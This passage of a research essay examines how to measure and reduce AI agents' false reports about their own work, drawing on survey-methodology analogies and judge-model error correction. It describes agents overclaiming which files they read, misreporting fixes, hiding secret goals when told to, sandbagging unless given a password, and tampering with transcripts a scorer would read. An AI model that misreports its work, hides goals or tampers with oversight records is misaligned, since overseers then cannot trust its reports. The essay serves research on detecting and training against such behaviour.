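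| | Log: opened | Log: not opened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it opened the file | 665 | 90 | 755 |
| Says it did not | 35 | 210 | 245 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The net bias is 5.5 percentage points and the gross error is 12.5%. The agent falsely claims to have opened 30% of the files it didn't open and denies opening 5% of those it did. If the two rates were similar, poor record-keeping would explain the errors well. The large difference here suggests that the errors lean toward making the work look complete.

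The table contains 1,000 files but only ten runs. If an agent reports that it read every file in a run, it is wrong about each one it didn't open, so one bad report can produce dozens of errors. The margin of error should therefore depend mainly on the number of runs, which researchers can easily increase.

For many tasks, such as fixing a login page, nobody can list every step the agent might take. Checkers can still work in both directions, as auditors do with a sales ledger. They can look for evidence behind each claim in the report, then check whether the agent reported the important actions in the transcript, such as deleting a file or changing a password.

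### Matching a claim to the right action

Researchers know which transcript belongs to a report, but they still have to find the part that supports each claim. An agent may have done something very similar to what it says it did. For example, it might run a program's tests at 10:05, change the program at 10:09 and report at 10:10 that all the tests pass. A checker who looks for a successful test run will find the one from 10:05, but that run came before the change.

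In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. The agent had uploaded the fix, but the time of the merge showed that it came too late to be included. The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix.

Agents can also make a real change but misreport what they changed. Another user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in a program. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page and reported that the message would show up on the card. A judge model that checks only whether the agent made an edit would accept this report.

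Smyth and colleagues count only lines that appear in just one file, which avoids a simpler version of this problem. Many files in a project may begin with the same license notice, so a notice in the tool results could have come from any of them. Their rule is like using Fellegi and Sunter's method for linking records to match people only on details that no two people share.

Which agent read the files also matters. Counting subagents' reads, as Smyth and colleagues did, is reasonable if the claim is that the review covered all the files, but not if the claim is "I checked every file myself". Researchers could record which agent made each read and decide claim by claim whose reads count.

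Repeating a test later can't replace this work. It can show whether the program works, but *Knowing When to Stop* points out that an outside check can't establish what the agent verified during its own run.

Some claims will have no clear match in the records. *Knowing When to Stop* labels claims as supported, contradicted or, when there is no evidence either way, unresolved. If 70 of 100 claims are supported, 15 are contradicted and 15 are unresolved, then between 15% and 30% are false. Counting the unresolved claims as false would repeat the mistake of concluding that everyone missing from a voter file lied about voting. Dropping them would mean assuming that they are false as often as the rest.

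### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model makes mistakes even when it has the right part of the transcript. Researchers can correct the overall rate if they know how often it makes them. They need two numbers, which they can estimate by having people label a random set of reports:

- Sensitivity is the share of overclaims that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of honest reports that it leaves unflagged.

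The judge flags some overclaims correctly and some honest reports by mistake. If the true rate of overclaims is *θ*, the flagged rate is therefore

sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *θ*, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

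If a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 12% of reports as overclaims, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. The estimate is so low because about four in five of the flagged reports are honest. In a set of 1,000 reports with 25 overclaims, the judge flags on average 22.5 of the overclaims and 97.5 of the 975 honest reports, for a total of 120.

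| Flagged by the judge | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | −6.3% |
| 10% | 0% |
| 12% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% |

A rate can't be negative, so the negative result in the first row means either that the judge is more accurate than researchers thought or that chance produced fewer flags than expected. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected for the errors of a judge that decided whether recommended products were in a catalog. For films, the correction relied on only three labeled examples of items outside the catalog, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

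The same study shows why a corrected rate is little help in judging individual reports. The judge wrongly accepted or rejected 24 items, but 8 errors in one direction partly offset 16 in the other, so the estimated rate moved by only four percentage points. The people who labeled the items could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have led them to agree with the judge more often and made it look more accurate than it was.

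Small errors in specificity matter most when overclaims are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that looked for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. If that judge flagged 6% of cases, the corrected rate would be 3.3%. Two more false alarms among the 94 labeled examples would lower that rate to 0.8%. The researchers included the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity in their margins of error by repeatedly drawing new values for both.

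They also had to assume that the judge would be equally accurate on pairs of human reviews, which their labeled examples didn't include. The equivalent assumption for agents seems risky, because a judge tested on reports with statements like "I read all 240 files" may be less accurate on reports from a model that writes "the review covered the main modules". Researchers who compare models should label some reports from each model.

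A judge can be too weak for the formula to help. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2 found no defects in one set of conversations, but the set could still have contained some. If 10% of conversations had a defect and the judge never raised a false alarm, it would flag 2% of all conversations on average. It would flag none in about one in eight samples of 100 conversations.

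Sensitivity and specificity must also be measured on the same unit as the flagged rate, whether that is claims or reports. Yang and colleagues' detector correctly cleared 97.8% of faithful claims, and reports in their data contained nearly six tested claims on average. If false alarms are independent, an entirely honest report with six claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. The detector's specificity per report would then be about 87%, and researchers who used 97.8% to correct a rate per report would greatly overestimate the share of dishonest reports.

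### Showing the agent its own log

Survey respondents who consult receipts and checkbooks make fewer errors about when events happened, and researchers can give an AI agent a far better record than a checkbook. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) inserted the true activity log before the report in cases where agents had acted without authorization and then asked for permission. The share of false reports fell only from 80% to 71%. If agents had reported falsely mainly because they had lost track of what they did, the log should have helped much more.

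Memory aids may still help with other kinds of report. An agent asked to review 221 files may have all the tool results in its context and still not have counted how many files it opened. If it is given a full log, it still has to count them, but a line such as "opened 136 of 221 files" gives it the total. Researchers could give one group of agents no help, a second the full log and a third only the count. If agents reported much more accurately with the count than with the full log, the main problem would be keeping track of the work.

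Logs should also help the main agent more when subagents have done the reading. A list of the files they opened would give it information it may never have seen, whereas its own log mostly repeats what it already has.

Some questions about a run can't be answered from any log. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model secretly chooses a number from 1 to 10 and replies only "DONE". Suppose the model runs without randomness until the user asks for the number, and only then picks its words partly at random. It may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. Its internal state was the same in both runs before it answered, so it can't have chosen different numbers earlier and came up with the number when it answered. An agent's explanation of why it skipped a file could arise in the same way, so researchers should rely more on agents' accounts of what they did than on their accounts of why.

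### Telling the agent that someone will check

In Hanmer and colleagues' experiment, warning people that researchers would look up their voting records reduced false claims of having voted by nearly a third. The closest AI experiments mostly changed the instructions for the report and did not warn the model that its report would be checked.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined what six models reported after a tool had failed. Each model worked under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to be transparent, and a required form with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. People judged the 3,600 responses.

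| | No special instruction | Told to be transparent | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Made up details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The last row is important because an agent can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing. Here the responses became more useful as they became more accurate. The form changed several things at once, though, so the experiment can't show which change worked. Since the benchmark concerns failures, it also can't show whether the form makes agents report failures that didn't happen.

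A smaller experiment suggests that agents often leave out evidence because nobody has asked for it. In *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), 7% of coding agents' ordinary reports listed the commands the agent had run, compared with 70% when there was a written agreement about what to deliver. The share of reports that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%, although agents did the work equally well in both groups. An agent that lists its limitations only when asked may just be following the usual format for a report, whereas a person who doesn't mention a bankruptcy until asked may be hiding it.

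When a model reports more cautiously after a warning that researchers will check the records, the reason is hard to determine. A person who hears the warning can weigh the risk of being caught. For a model, the warning is also part of the text from which it produces its answer, and it may have learned that careful reports usually follow such warnings. It could then write more cautiously without anything like a fear of being caught. It might also deny work it had done, so a test of warnings needs to measure both false claims and false denials.

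Researchers could separate these effects by telling some agents that someone will check their claims about files but not their claims about tests, and asking other agents only to be accurate. If the warning improved only the claims about files, the agents would seem to be responding to the check. If it improved both kinds equally, and no more than the request for accuracy did, they would probably be following an instruction to be careful.

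In any such test, a model may already suspect that someone is watching. Smyth and colleagues avoided test-like wording for this reason. They point out that if models overclaim more when they think nobody is observing them, the benchmark's rates are too low. A warning would also look less effective in a test than in ordinary use, because the group without the warning would already expect a check. Warnings could even do harm, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident expected the scorer to read their transcripts and so tried to tamper with them.

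### Training honesty where reports can be checked

Danish taxpayers declared nearly all the income that third parties reported to the tax authority, but a far smaller share of their other income. AI agents trained to report honestly might similarly do so only where developers can check their reports. Developers can reward accurate reports only where they know the truth, but they need honest reports most where they don't. Two studies from 2025 tested whether honesty trained on cases developers can check carries over to cases they can't.

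Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. As a control, it got the same tasks without a secret goal.

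Before the training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted the goal when asked directly, and it falsely admitted one in only 0% to 1% of control cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals admitted with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. The check measured both true and false admissions, so a general habit of confessing can't explain the result.

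Still, reporting on work is a different task from admitting a secret goal. Li and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the instructions contained a secret goal, whether or not the model had achieved it, and rates of achieving it ranged from 45% to 100% depending on the task. The model could admit the goal by repeating its instructions, but to report its work accurately, it would also have to keep track of what it had done. The model also denied or refused more often when the researchers left out an opening multiple-choice question and asked more open ones. Users who read a work report usually haven't asked any such question.

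Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested honesty training on Claude models in five settings where the models often gave false answers. Researchers had trained three of the models to lie or to hide what they could do. The training used unrelated examples in which users encouraged the model to deceive and it answered honestly. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

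That is a substantial improvement on subjects the training hadn't covered, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest. One of the five settings also exaggerates the gain somewhat, because it used only questions that the original model had answered falsely. Its starting score was therefore 0%, and even random changes in the model's answers would have raised it.

Another setting shows why admissions alone are a poor measure of honesty. Wang and colleagues trained a model to do badly at math unless the prompt contained a password. When they let it continue the conversation after answering, it called 77% of its wrong solutions wrong, but it also called 40% of its correct ones wrong. If half of its solutions were correct, about one admission in three would be false.

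Both studies show that honesty can extend to subjects left out of the training. But the researchers had to know the truth to measure the results, so the studies don't show what happens when a model can tell that nobody is able to check. OpenAI's training of its models on impossible tasks is a reason for caution, since it seems to have helped most with tasks of the same kind.

Developers who penalize only false claims can also teach an agent to claim very little. Yang and colleagues suggest testing the scoring method on three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. Only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but it hadn't finished one of them. An accurate correction would name that one, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide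 the work the agent had done.

Researchers could run a test closer to real work reports by training agents to report honestly only on which files they opened, then checking their claims about something else, such as whether a background program kept running. The agents' transcripts wouldn't show whether it had, but a monitor they couldn't access would. The researchers could tell half of the agents about the monitor and compare both groups' false claims and false denials with those of agents that had no honesty training.
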